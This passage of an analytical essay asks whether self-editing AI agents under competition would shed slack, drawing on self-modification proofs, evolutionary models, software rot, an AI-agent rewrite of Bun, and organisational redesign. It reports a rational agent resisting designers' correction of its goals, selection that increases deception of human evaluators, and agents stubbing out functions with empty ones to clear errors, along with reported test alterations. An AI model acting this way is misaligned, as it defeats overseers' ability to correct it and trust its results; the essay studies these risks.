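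- If it scores future outcomes with whatever utility function it will have by then, it makes the change and stops caring about chess.
- If it doesn't take into account that the change will affect its later behaviour, it is indifferent and might make the change by accident.
- If it foresees the effect and judges it by its present goals, it leaves its utility function alone, because the altered agent would win fewer games.

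Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent of the last kind. Every later version serves the original goals as well as the original agent would have. The agent can still make useful edits, such as changes that let it reach the same decisions faster.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own standards. Such an agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its goals. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar things usually lowers its expected reward. If the firm's games are a form of exploration, this kind of rationality could lead the firm to delete them even though they would have been worthwhile.

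Goal preservation protects values better than it protects habits. If the firm values games for their own sake, it has a reason to keep valuing them, although it might stop playing until it is richer. It has no such reason to keep the games if they are only a by-product of training.

### Small mistakes over many edits

The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent's choices are only close to the best.

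In their model, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one step away counts for 99% as much as one now. The most it can earn in total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Suppose the first version's choices, including its choice of successors, fall short of the best possible total by at most ε. At step *t*, the expected loss from then on, compared with keeping the original version, can be as large as

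min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is that the first version discounts distant losses. If a later version will lose an amount δ from step *t* onwards, the first version counts this as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. It accepts any plan for which that figure is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). The second term is there because an agent can't lose more than everything. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows like this:

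| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.027 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 917 | about 100 |

An agent that reaches this limit might work perfectly for 917 steps and then never do anything useful again. The collapse is so far away that preventing it is worth less than 0.01 to the first version. An agent with the same small flaw but no ability to edit itself would fall short by at most 0.01 at any step.

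Less patient agents can deteriorate sooner. The bound reaches its maximum by about step 67 with γ = 0.9, but takes about 11,500 steps with γ = 0.999. If competition forces the firm to focus on this quarter's income, it has less reason to care whether its later versions still work.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that most agents need not do so badly. In the model, the agent can make any edit at any time, and nobody ever corrects it. Suppose instead that an unedited copy of the agent checked every hundred steps whether the current version was still within 0.01 of the best, and repaired it if not. By the same formula, the expected loss would never exceed about 0.027. But the copy would have to keep judging a changing agent accurately, and checks can fail, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

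In this model, an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about the world does not get worse as it edits itself, because it keeps choosing the edits that are best according to those beliefs. But even its first version can do very badly. If the agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at every step, the bound on its loss is 99.5 out of 100 from the beginning. Losses can get this large in a world where a single unlucky event ends all later reward.

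Errors in self-knowledge can probably compound too. The agents in the model always know exactly what a new version will do, so they can be wrong only about the outside world. If the firm misjudges how an edit will change it, it will choose a worse edit than it could have, and the damaged version will make the next choice.

### Competition between lineages

One agent's decline does not have to weaken the whole population, because rivals whose successors stay in good condition can replace it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process as a branching tree in which each program designs successors, those successors design their own, and no design appears twice. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that people give to its descendants, so it determines how many descendants there are.

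Long-run success in the model depends on a program's *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. If *Z*(*s*) is the number of descendants after *s* generations, starting from one program, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows. (Clade metaproductivity, the measure behind the Huxley machine, concerns the best descendant rather than the number of descendants.) Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After ten generations, A has 2 descendants and B has about 38. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's line takes over even though A itself was fitter.

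In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs just one successor and each successor is a little worse than its parent, because selection then has no alternatives to act on. Most animal offspring closely resemble their parents, so natural selection can usually retain the parent's design when a change is harmful, but a self-designing program might replace its whole design in one step.

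Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest value the population can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of faithful copies that never change again. For any fitness level just below the maximum, a program above that level eventually appears and founds a faithful line, which keeps growing at the same rate forever. The rest of the population can't keep up, because any program above that level also loses part of its offspring to faithful lines. Since this is true of every level just below the maximum, nearly the whole population ends up close to the maximum.

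Giving each program some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself guarantees only a lower bound on long-run average growth. Average fitness can still keep rising and falling.

The result implies that slack, such as games, will eventually almost disappear if it lowers fitness and the lineages can reach a top design without it, even if nearly every edit along the way is a mistake. But selection can't remove games if no program ever proposes a successor without them. Higher fitness also doesn't make the programs better for anyone else. In a version of the model where programs gain extra resources by misleading human evaluators, Harris finds that selection increases deception along with real ability.

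The proof gives no date for any of this. Once a design without games exists, the time it needs depends on its advantage. These figures are for a faithful line that grows faster than all its rivals by a fixed percentage and starts as one program in a million:

| Advantage per generation | Generations until it is half the population | Time if a generation lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 13 years |
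| 0.1% | 13,800 | 265 years |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 2,650 years |

The habits that cost the firm least could therefore survive for centuries even if removing them cost nothing. The table also leaves out the time it takes for someone to invent the leaner design. Harris's model tracks average shares of a population, so a design with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing always appears in some tiny amount, whereas in a market of a thousand firms it would probably never appear.

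The model leaves out much else, as Harris acknowledges. Programs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or respond to what others are doing. Each program's fitness is also fixed, so an edit can't lose its value when rivals copy it. This matters because faithful copies eventually take over almost the whole population, and redesign nearly stops. In a market, such copies would be easy to exploit, as KataGo was.

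### Survival of the flattest

Harris also describes an older model from biology in which the fittest design can lose. Suppose a fitness landscape has a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. Organisms on the narrow peak leave more offspring, but even a small mutation makes those offspring much less fit, while most mutants on the broad peak remain fairly fit. If mutations are frequent enough, the population settles on the broad peak, an outcome known as "survival of the flattest". Harris cites experiments with viruses that support this prediction.

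In Harris's version, a population's long-run growth rate is the height of its peak multiplied by

(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2)

where *d* is the number of traits that can mutate and ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. Suppose typical mutations are a tenth as large as the broad peak is wide, and the other peak is half as wide:

| Number of traits | How much taller the narrow peak must be to win |
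|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | about 146 times as tall |

With many traits, robustness can matter far more than peak performance. Harris warns that the model assumes mutations are equally likely in every direction, which isn't true of agents that design their successors on purpose. But deliberate edits also have side effects, as Hunter and colleagues found with fine-tuning. A design that tolerates small unintended changes should therefore still have some advantage.

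This is a reason for competing agents to keep some spare capacity. A firm with a second route planner and 10% more vans than it needs is less efficient than its leanest rival, but it can survive an edit that breaks something. The games would benefit from this only if they also helped the firm cope with its own mistakes. The advantage disappears when an agent stops changing. If a design copies itself exactly, ν is zero and the taller peak wins, even if it is very narrow.

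## Why large software systems stay unoptimised

Competing companies have been editing large programs for about sixty years, so ordinary software gives some idea of how self-redesign might go. A company can read every line of its own code and test changes on a copy, but most commercial code is still slower and more tangled than good programmers know how to make it.

### How code becomes hard to change

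A *regression* is a change that breaks something that worked before. Many regressions come from hidden dependencies. Suppose the firm's route planner writes a temporary file, and years ago someone in billing wrote code that reads delivery times from it. The route planner's code contains no reference to billing, so a programmer who removes the file has no warning that this will break the invoices.

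Outside users create the same problem. The Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including its bugs, whatever the documentation promises.

Programmers also forget why the code is the way it is. If the dispatch system waits two seconds before sending each order, the delay may be pointless, or it may prevent a fault in a partner's system. The person who knew the reason may have left, and the code records only the delay. Tests help, but they check only the behaviour somebody thought to check. A program with 30 on-off settings has about a billion configurations, and no team tests more than a tiny fraction of them.

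In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360 and began writing what became eight laws of software evolution. The first is that people must keep adapting a program they use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The second is that a program's complexity rises as it changes, unless someone works to reduce it. Together they imply that a growing share of the work on a program goes into keeping it manageable.

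Lehman expected growth to slow as a result. But in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu (2000) found that the growth of the Linux operating system was speeding up. Much of the new code was in drivers, which connect Linux to particular devices and depend little on each other. So the second law's exception, for systems whose developers work to limit complexity, matters a great deal.

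Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing a fault has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. If that chance is *r*, and each new fault needs a fix with the same risk, clearing one original fault takes on average

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

fixes, or between 1.25 and 2 on Brooks's figures. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes to four large operating systems and found that at least 15% to 24% were wrong. This counts fixes that failed to cure the original fault as well as those that caused a new one. It gives about 1.2 to 1.3 fixes per fault, so repair makes steady progress, but 43% of the bad fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

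### Unused performance

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, took a simple program that multiplies two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and made it faster in stages, on the same computer throughout:

| Version | Seconds | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| Work shared between processor cores | 70 | 366 |
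| Work divided to suit the processor's fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Hand-picked instructions for that kind of processor | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Even the last version reached only about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak. But few people would multiply large tables in plain Python, because they can call a library that experts have already optimised. The example shows how much faster unoptimised code can become, but most programs have much less to gain.

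Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, is a more typical case. Although it has 22 million downloads a month, until 2026 the time it took to print an object grew with the square of the object's number of properties. According to Bun's notes on version 1.4.1, fixing this cut the time for an object with 16,000 properties from 140 milliseconds to 3.2.

Programmers leave performance unused partly because they want other things more. The lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) lists reliability, clarity, portability and many other properties as more important than performance. Leiserson calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can give it up to get the other properties. When he asked his students what else came before performance, their first answers were deadlines and cost. The last step in the table shows this trade-off, since it makes the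 program faster by tying it to one kind of processor.

The saving is also often tiny. If the firm adds up its fuel bills once a month with a program that uses a few cents of server time, making that program a thousand times faster saves less than a dollar a year. If table multiplication takes 10% of a larger program's running time, making the multiplication 60,000 times faster shortens the total running time by only 10%.

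### Hanson's argument that adapted systems grow rigid

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that systems in general become more fragile, and harder to adapt to new contexts, as they adapt to old ones. He applies this to brains, species and product designs as well as software.

His explanation divides a system into content, which people can add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. For the delivery firm, a new customer is content. The assumption that every van starts and ends its day at the same depot is architecture if the software for routes, wages and insurance relies on it. As the firm adds code that fits this assumption, the assumption becomes harder to drop, until building a new system is easier.

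Programmers can slow this decay by *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In a later Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that refactoring rarely stops decay unless the system is small and simple, its environment is stable, or its designers put in extraordinary effort. He thinks companies have the same problem, and that society stays healthy by replacing them. In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he says half the companies in the S&P 500 share index were not in it twenty years ago.

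He extends the argument to brain emulations, which would grow fragile with experience. After a few subjective centuries, their owners would have to replace them with copies of fresh scans of young humans, who would still like games. If competing agents regularly replace themselves with new, unoptimised ones, each replacement brings back some slack in the form of unproductive habits. A buyer could choose replacements without these habits, but only from the fresh minds available.

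The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had already disputed the rule in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). His counterexamples are Linux, the web server Apache and the language Java, which have become more flexible over decades of continual changes. He credits modularity, testing and tools that record every change. He expects heavily edited programs to age more slowly than neglected ones. If updates really damaged software, he argues, the edited programs should age faster, and the damage should be measurable. A reader of Lemire's blog suggested that very stable and very active programs both do well, while those updated only occasionally suffer.

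Hanson replies that Lemire's examples lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change. This may be right, but it makes the rule hard to test. Any long-lived system can count as one whose core architecture didn't need to change, unless someone can identify that architecture in advance.

Hanson himself offers an exception. Species that live in many environments seem to have kept their ability to adapt over hundreds of millions of years, or life would have died out. He suspects that they never evolved an efficient way to prevent decay and simply kept using a lot of resources to do it, since their individual bodies still age.

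It is also unclear how much of this applies to minds. In the 2016 exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson compares the brain to decades-old software for which nobody has the original code. Rafal Smigrodzki objects that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles. As evidence, he points out that a few hundred electrodes can bypass large parts of the nervous system and still move a limb. Hanson answers that most software is at least that modular.

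A commenter on Overcoming Bias makes a stronger objection, that artificial neural networks are less brittle than hand-written programs. A program usually won't run with a change half-finished. A network changes by small numerical steps and still works after each one, so it can learn a new task by building on the old ones. Hanson doubts that this would hold for complex systems, since networks have architectures too.

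Later experiments partly support each side. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better on new tasks than a much simpler network, which looks like Hanson's decay. But the networks kept learning when the researchers continually reset a small fraction of their least-used units to random values, which takes far less work than starting again.

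### Rewriting or repairing

A company with a rigid program can rewrite it or repair it gradually. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter *The Pulse* explains why rewrites overrun. A team estimates that a rewrite will take nine months, but other programmers meanwhile add features to the old version, and after nine months the team has six more months of work to copy them. If the old version grows at a fraction *h* of the speed at which the team rewrites it, the job takes 1/(1 − *h*) times as long as planned. Here *h* is 6/9, so nine months become 27. A ban on new features shortens the rewrite but gives competitors time to get ahead.

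The best-known failure is the web browser Netscape, whose developers abandoned most of the old code in 1998 and began again. Joel Spolsky (2000), in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, called this the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. He argued that the ugly parts of old code are often fixes for real problems, which a rewrite throws away. By 2000 Netscape had gone almost three years without a major release, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer took over the market. Netscape would probably have lost much of its market anyway, because Microsoft gave its browser away with Windows. The rewrite eventually succeeded as engineering, since its code became the basis of Firefox, but it came too late to help the company.

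Firefox's developers later took a more gradual approach. In 2017 they replaced only the component that works out how each part of a page should look. This worked because the component had a clear boundary. They wrote the new one in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The new component could use several processor cores at once, which two earlier attempts had failed to make the old one do. Diane Hosfelt (2019) found in *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* that Rust would have prevented 51 of the old component's 69 known security faults.

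### An AI rewrite in eleven days

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the language Zig into Rust, as its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner has an interest in the result because he now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the Claude model he used. Bun had a long history of crashes and memory leaks (memory that a program fails to release), and many of these errors are impossible in ordinary Rust.

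The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy translated a file, and two others checked the translation for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point the agents started getting rid of such errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change their instructions. After eleven days the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms.

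The translation cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand. The new version is 2% to 5% faster. A company that saved 4% of its server bill this way would recover the cost within a year if its bill was above about $4 million. If it instead paid three engineers $200,000 each to do the work by hand, its bill would have to be at least $15 million. This kind of change is now much cheaper, but still too expensive for many companies.

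The tests contained more than a million checks but missed at least 19 regressions, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check contained a line that updated a list. Zig always runs that line, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for the developers but failed for users.

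In another case, an agent put in a temporary number that nobody replaced. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that was already in the Zig version.

Sumner counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed, or about seven for each regression. That ratio is close to the rate of bad fixes that Yin and colleagues found, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

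Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the tests to check a million lines that no person had reviewed, when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley also has a stake in the argument, but his point holds for any behaviour the tests didn't cover. He adds that Bun could have had some of the speed and size improvements years earlier without leaving Zig. The Dutch site Techzine reported complaints that the developers had altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them.

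The release took much longer than the translation. Sumner merged the new code in mid-May and announced a stable version for July 7, but it didn't come out until the second half of August. Tero Piirainen, a long-time user, lists the broken promises in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* and notes that more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Agents could write changes quickly, but deciding which ones to accept still took time.

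Independent tests support some of Sumner's claims. Prisma, a company that runs software on Bun, repeated a test in which the old version's memory use had grown until the system killed the process. Memory use stayed flat on the Rust version. The Rust version also fixed a problem where a pool of database connections froze when the system resumed after a pause.

### Translation and redesign

The agents had an unusual advantage in this task because the old version of Bun defined the correct behaviour. Bun's tests are written in a third language and work with either version. Whenever the two versions behaved differently, the agents could assume the new one was wrong.

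Speeding up existing code is similar, because the faster version has to produce the same results. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of that time. An AI system thus helped speed up the training of its own successors, but the task had an exact measure of success.

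Redesign is harder because the old behaviour is no longer the standard. If the firm changes how it chooses which districts to serve, a difference from the old version could be an improvement or a fault. Sumner chose to keep Bun's architecture and leave redesign for later. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks where Rust doesn't enforce all its safety rules. In an online discussion, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one programmer objects that the $165,000 didn't buy a finished rewrite, since the team still has to turn the translation into good Rust.

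Long-term maintenance is also harder than a single translation. *SWE-CI* (2026) tests how well agents develop a program through many rounds of changes, taken from real project histories that average 71 changes over 233 days. Most of the models tested avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two did so in more than half. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Even small regressions matter here, because later changes build on the broken code.

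AI can make repair easier too. Microsoft researchers used an AI system to search Rust's standard library, the shared code that most Rust programs rely on. They found several memory faults, including places where the library wrongly assumed that user-supplied code would behave correctly (Bae, 2026, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*). An agent with such tools could find more of its own hidden dependencies before changing anything. But a tool that finds violations of a known rule can't determine whether the firm should keep its games, because no rule covers that decision.

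### Rivals with the same problem

A company with slow, tangled code can survive because its competitors' code is no better. Suppose every delivery firm spends 20% of its income on servers and could avoid a third of that spending. Each firm wastes nearly 7% of its income, but none has an advantage over the others, and customers pay for the waste. As with the games, this lasts only while the waste is hard for every firm to remove, and tools like those Sumner used are available to any firm that can pay.

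New competitors can also avoid the problem by starting without old code. Node, the older program that Bun competes with, has to become faster without breaking its existing users' projects. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that Bun could start with a version that worked for perhaps 90% of Node's projects. A few years later, Bun had half a million lines of code and many users of its own, and rewriting it by hand in another programming language had become impractical. So competition can replace rigid systems even if it can't repair them, but the replacements soon become rigid too.

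Legacy code is therefore a good comparison for traits that use few resources, are hard to notice and are hard to separate from useful ones. It is a weaker comparison for large, visible expenses. A company may tolerate thousands of slow functions it has never measured, yet close a department that takes 2% of its budget and has no customers. The firm knows what its games cost, so the games are more like the department, unless deleting them means changing the network that plans its routes.

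## Planned redesign of organisations and states

Human organisations redesigned themselves under competition long before software existed, for example by closing departments. Sociologists have followed thousands of newspapers, airlines, banks and other firms from founding to failure, so they can check whether the firms that changed survived longer.

### Why selection might favour firms that stay the same

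In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed structural inertia theory. They argued that customers, lenders and employees prefer organisations that deliver the same quality each time and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organisation needs settled roles and routines that it can reproduce every day, but these also make it hard to change. Selection therefore favours rigid organisations as a by-product of favouring reliable and accountable ones. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, inertia also increases with age and size.

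According to the theory, some features are more dangerous to change than others. Hannan and Freeman list four core features, from hardest to easiest to change: mission, form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. A university can replace its textbooks every year but would struggle to switch from liberal arts to vocational training. For the delivery firm, changing its invoices would be peripheral, while selling its vans and hiring people who drive their own cars would be a core change.

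New organisations are often said to fail more than old ones, because their staff are still learning their jobs and outsiders don't yet trust them. Hannan and Freeman argued that a firm that changes a core feature returns to something like this early state. They also thought that in an uncertain world, leaders' guesses about which changes will help are close to random. If so, premise 3 does not hold for firms, and since every change does some harm, firms that change should fail more often on average.

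It is uncertain how an organisation's risk of failure changes with age. Hannan (1998), in *Rethinking Age Dependence in Organizational Mortality*, described conflicting claims that the risk falls, that it rises and then falls, and that it simply rises.

### Newspapers and start-ups

In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory using 193 years of data on 1,011 Finnish newspapers. They estimated that a newspaper's risk of closing rose immediately after a change, such as a change in how often it came out, and then declined over time. A newspaper that had just changed was also more likely to make another change of the same kind, and this effect faded too.

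Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a reorganisation adds 4 percentage points to that risk in the first year and half as much in each following year. A new reorganisation starts the sequence again, so frequent reorganisation keeps the added risk from fading.

| What the firm does | Chance of failing within ten years |
|---|---|
| Never reorganises | 18% |
| Reorganises once, with no benefit | 25% |
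| Reorganises once and halves its ordinary risk to 1% | 17% |
| Reorganises every year, with no benefit | 46% |

Even the reorganisation that halves the ordinary risk takes eight years to break even. A firm that judged it after three years would conclude it was a mistake and might reorganise again.

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) studied 154 technology companies in Silicon Valley, none more than ten years old when they entered the sample. Interviewers asked founders how they had meant to attract, choose and supervise staff, and asked the current chief executives the same thing. One common change was from informal control by colleagues to formal procedures. The researchers then followed the companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed.

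Changing this employment model roughly tripled the rate of failure, after adjusting for industry, revenue and other factors. If 10% of companies that kept their model failed over some period, about 27% of those that changed it would. Hiring a chief executive from outside made no appreciable difference to survival, although it slowed the growth of companies' market value. Hannan and colleagues think the employment model matters more because it is what employees believe they signed up for, and they could easily leave in a tight labour market.

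The interviews came before the failures, so the companies can't have changed their employment models in response to failing. But early trouble could have caused both the changes and the failures. The researchers also didn't know when each change had happened, so they couldn't tell whether the danger faded as it did for the newspapers. Accounting for a company's age did not significantly improve their predictions of failure, which does not fit well with the idea that change is dangerous because it makes a firm new again.

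### Why the evidence conflicts

Similar studies cover wineries, radio stations, airlines and bicycle makers. Hannan and colleagues report that most of the researchers saw their results as support for the theory. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, are less convinced, noting that change often did not raise death rates and that even for short-term harm, some studies find it and others find the reverse.

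Unmeasured differences between firms can bias estimates of how a change affects performance. Suppose firm A earns a 20% margin and firm B earns 5%. After five years A expands its product range, which lowers its margin to 18%, while B never changes. If a researcher pools ten years of data from both firms, the average margin is 10% without the change and 18% after it. The change appears to add 8 percentage points, although it lowered A's margin by 2. Changes that struggling firms tend to make, such as replacing the boss, look worse than they are for the same reason.

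The solution is to compare each firm only with its own past. Beck and colleagues found that this gave very different results from the standard method. It works for profits or growth but not for survival, because a firm fails only once and has no earlier failures to compare. Differences between organisations also affect the finding that change leads to more change. If some newspapers tend to change more often than others, most of those that have already changed three times will be the change-prone ones, and they will soon change again even if one change does not cause the next.

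Popular writing on management claims that 70% of change programmes fail. Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), traced five published versions of this claim and found no valid and reliable evidence behind it. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, the most quoted version, in a *Harvard Business Review* article from 2000, calls the figure a "brutal fact" and gives no source. Burnes and Jackson, in *Success and failure in organizational change* (2011), published in the same journal as Hughes's paper, wrote that there was substantial evidence for the 70% figure. Hughes later complained that other academics had cited his paper as support for the claim it disputed.

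A single failure rate for planned organisational change would mean little. These changes range from moving office to merging with another company, and feedback on how they turned out is often hard to get (Stouten et al., 2018).

### Scientific forestry

States redesign on a larger scale than organisations do, and usually with less competition. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott asked why so many large schemes to improve people's lives had ended badly. He thought the worst disasters needed four conditions together: a simplified official picture of a complicated society, great confidence in scientific planning (which he called high modernism), a state with the power to impose its plan, and a population too weak to resist.

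His opening example is a forest. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a predictable income from timber, so they recorded forests as a quantity of saleable wood. Foresters then changed the forests to suit the records:

1. They cleared the old mixed woodland, including the underbrush and dead wood.
2. They replanted with one species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows.
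3. The first crop grew very well, and unskilled crews could count and fell it easily.
4. The second crop, planted roughly 80 years after the first, grew noticeably worse.

A forester whom Scott quotes put the eventual loss of production at 20% to 30%. The old forest's varied litter had fed the soil, and the first spruces used up the nutrients it left. Underbrush and hollow trees had sheltered birds and insects that ate pests, and the mix of species and ages had limited the damage from any one storm or disease. Foresters later tried to replace some of what had been lost by putting up nesting boxes and bringing in ant colonies. Villagers had also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which had appeared in the timber records.

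The planners may not have made a mistake by their own standards. At 3% interest, a loss 80 years later counts for less than a tenth as much as the same loss today, so a 25% smaller second crop matters only as much as a 2.3% smaller first crop. A planner who had foreseen the whole decline might still have gone ahead. The forest lost something useful because the benefit came too late to influence the decision, much as the animals lose their magnetic shields between solar flares.

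### Villages in Tanzania

Tanzania's government wanted to move its scattered rural population into villages, where it could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where people would farm together. President Julius Nyerere first tried persuasion, but few people moved. In 1973 he made the move compulsory, and within about three years officials had relocated at least 5 million people, sometimes burning the old houses so nobody could go back.

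Officials often chose village sites along roads, which suited administrators better than farmers. A family that had farmed the same land for decades knew which plots stayed damp in a dry year, and spread its risk by growing several crops in different places. In the new village, its fields might be miles away, on soil it had never worked. Many people worked as little as they could on the communal land. Harvests fell, and the country had to import large amounts of food.

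A drought and a sharp rise in oil prices also hit in those years, so the resettlement was not solely to blame. The scheme partly achieved its other aims, since primary school enrolment rose steeply during the 1970s. But the farmers' knowledge of their old plots was useless in the new villages, and nobody had counted the loss of that knowledge as a drawback of the move.

### Knowledge the planner doesn't have

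Scott calls this kind of knowledge *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical skill that people learn through experience and find hard to write down. One of his examples, which Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) also cites, comes from a Malaysian village where red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An elderly man laid dried palm fronds near the tree because he knew that black ants would lay their eggs there and that the ants that hatched would attack the red ones. He had to know the habits of both kinds of ant and the right few weeks to act.

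Companies depend on metis too. In 1999 Xerox merged 36 billing centres into three and moved its 15,000 sales staff from regional jobs to jobs organised by industry. Salespeople who had known their local customers now had to sell to strangers, and they spent much of their time fixing billing errors. Staff left, sales fell, and within 18 months the company removed its new chief executive. Strong new competitors had also appeared, so the reorganisation was probably only part of the cause.

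The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on consists of temporary local facts, such as which lorry is half empty this afternoon, and no central office could gather them all in time. Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn from prices what they needed to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

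Scott resisted the comparison with Hayek, though the Schumacher Center for a New Economics thinks his cases support the same conclusion. One difference is that Scott doesn't exempt markets. *The link between James C. Scott’s Seeing Like a State*, from Preserved Stories, summarises him as saying that free-market systems were just as capable as socialist ones of bringing the four conditions together.

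Sometimes nobody has the knowledge any more. In 1929 the writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton said the reformer should first find out what the fence was for, and then he might be allowed to remove it. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, calls *Seeing Like a State* the book Chesterton would have written if he had gone into economic history.

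Chesterton's fence is the rule that you shouldn't remove something until you know its original purpose. It resembles Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why evolution hasn't already made an improvement, but answering that question means finding a reason to expect a gain. The rule works well for things that someone put in place deliberately. The firm's games were an accident of training, so they may have no purpose, in which case a firm following the rule could never delete them. The rule also doesn't account for the danger of leaving things in place, as Knight Capital did with its unused Power Peg code.

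### Scott's critics, and plans that worked

Scott chose famous disasters, so his cases can suggest why plans fail but not how often. Understanding Society reads him as objecting to high modernism combined with state power. He isn't against science or planning as such. Others question his history. Vandergeest and Peluso found that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization did more to spread professional forestry in the 1950s and 1960s than the colonial networks had, although many colonial foresters had joined it by then. So professionals also spread the method by teaching it to one another.

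Some very large plans have succeeded. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early one morning in September 1967, although most voters had opposed the idea in a referendum twelve years earlier. The government couldn't try it on a few streets first or introduce it gradually. It spent four years preparing road signs, junctions and buses, and lowered speed limits for the change. There was no surge in deaths. The plan worked because the planners could list nearly everything that depended on the side of the road, and because every driver wanted to switch once the others had.

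China's return to family farming was almost the opposite of the Tanzanian scheme. In 1978 some villagers in Anhui province secretly divided their collective's land among households, each of which could keep whatever it grew above a quota. Local leaders tolerated the experiment, harvests improved, and other places copied it. The share of collective farming teams using the system rose from about 1% in 1979 to 98% in 1983. The economist Justin Yifu Lin later attributed about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this reform. Farming depends heavily on local knowledge, and the reform returned most decisions to the people who had it, whereas the Tanzanian scheme took such decisions away from farmers.

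The timing of a redesign seems to matter for firms. Romanelli (1994) cites a study in which companies that transformed themselves all at once, after a basic change in their surroundings, did better over their lives than companies that never did so or did so repeatedly without a clear reason. The successful ones may have had better managers, who would have done well anyway.

### How far the comparison fits an agent

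A self-editing agent has three advantages over Nyerere's government. It can test a change on a copy of itself, which the government could not do with Tanzania. It can restore a saved version in minutes, whereas a mixed forest takes generations to grow back. It also bears the losses from its own mistakes, since the firm loses income if its deliveries go wrong. Officials in Tanzania's capital did not go hungry when the harvest failed.

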